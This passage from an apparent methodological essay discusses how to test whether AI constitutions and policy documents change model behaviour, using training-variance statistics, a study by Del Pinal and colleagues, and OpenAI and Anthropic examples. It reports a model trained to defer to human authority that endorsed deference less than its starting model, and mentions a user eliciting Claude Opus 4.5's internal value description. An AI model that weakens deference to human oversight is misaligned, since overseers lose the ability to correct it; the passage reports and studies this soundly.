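If models trained alike had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of 3.5. The gaps among virtue, duty and consequences in the first column are all smaller than that. Subordination trails the next-worst constitution by 8 points, which would be more than two standard errors. It also came last with all three sets of requests, each time in a separately trained model. If the constitutions were equally good, the chance of the same one coming last all three times would be about 1 in 16. This is reasonable evidence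 that the subordination constitution made the model less safe than the others did, at least with this starting network.

The evidence that the constitutions change rank is weaker. The consequences constitution ranked third when the training covered many kinds of harm and first when it covered only harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that constitutions differ in how well their effects carry over to new kinds of request. But on the harassment set, the consequences constitution beat the virtue constitution by 3.5 points, and two models trained on the same constitution could plausibly differ by that much.

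A second test found effects too large to attribute to chance. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse various ethical statements. After training on many kinds of harm, the consequences model sided with utilitarian ethics on 82% of the relevant items and with duty-based ethics on 13%. The duty model's figures were 16% and 63%. Both models started from the same network and were trained on the same requests and the same number of examples, so the content of their constitutions is by far the best explanation for the difference.

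Training did not always produce the behaviour a constitution called for. The subordination constitution requires deference to human authority, yet the model trained on it with a set covering many kinds of harm endorsed deference on only 33% of items, compared with 57% for the starting model. It mostly hedged and rarely disagreed outright. The two models trained on the same constitution with narrower sets endorsed deference on 68% and 63% of items. The broader set may have taught the model to hedge, or that training run may have been unusual. Repeating the training would help to settle this and would take little compute, since training all twelve models took only a few hours on one A100.

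### A new constitution and a new model

When a laboratory publishes a new policy document with a new model, outsiders have only one model for each version of the document, and the models usually come from different starting networks. A paired test can establish that the new model refuses more often than the old one, but not that the document caused the rise. The new model probably also had different pretraining data and other new training, and chance variation in training could affect the result too.

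A model's refusals may change without a change to any rule about them. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model o4-mini after less than a week, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The company had meant the update to improve the length of answers.

A constitution's publication date can mislead testers, as the Model Spec's can. Willison reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, but Anthropic did not publish its constitution until 21 January 2026. A tester who used that date to separate models trained under the old policy from those trained under the new one would have wrongly put Opus 4.5 in the old group.

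OpenAI announced four revisions of its Model Spec in its release notes between September 2025 and August 2026, and none of the announcements names a model trained on the new text. Sometimes the model changed before the Model Spec did. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions before launching it in August 2025, and added that style of refusal to the Model Spec on 12 September. On 3 October, the company updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and on 27 October it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. A test of the assistant just before and after either revision of the Model Spec could easily have missed the change in behaviour.

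A published document is better evidence of what a company intended. Askell told Lawfare that without one, people can't always tell whether a model's bad behaviour was deliberate or a mistake in training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. If a general-access model breaks a clear rule in the document, training probably fell short. If the model follows the rule, it may have learned it from the document, from other training data, or before anyone wrote the rule down.

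The policy's text can also provide a prediction to test. Suppose a new constitution requires the assistant to have the product's label before giving a child's dose. The new model refuses 70% of questions about children's doses, up from 20% for the old model, and 25% of similar questions about adults' doses, also up from 20%. A general increase in refusals would probably affect both groups, so the extra 45-point rise on the children's questions suggests a cause specific to children's doses.

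Luck in training could also affect one topic more than another. To judge how much, the tester can measure the same gap between children's and adults' questions in models released while the document stayed the same. OpenAI's notes list no revision of the Model Spec between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, but they list several new models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the gap never moved by more than 10 points from one of these models to the next, luck would be an unlikely explanation for a 45-point change, though new medical training data could still explain it.

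This method needs a rule specific enough for the tester to predict which answers it will change. Azar reports that Anthropic's 2026 constitution moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A principle such as honesty applies to almost every request, so the tester has few unaffected questions for comparison. The hard constraints are specific, but the older model probably already refused the requests they cover, leaving little change to measure.
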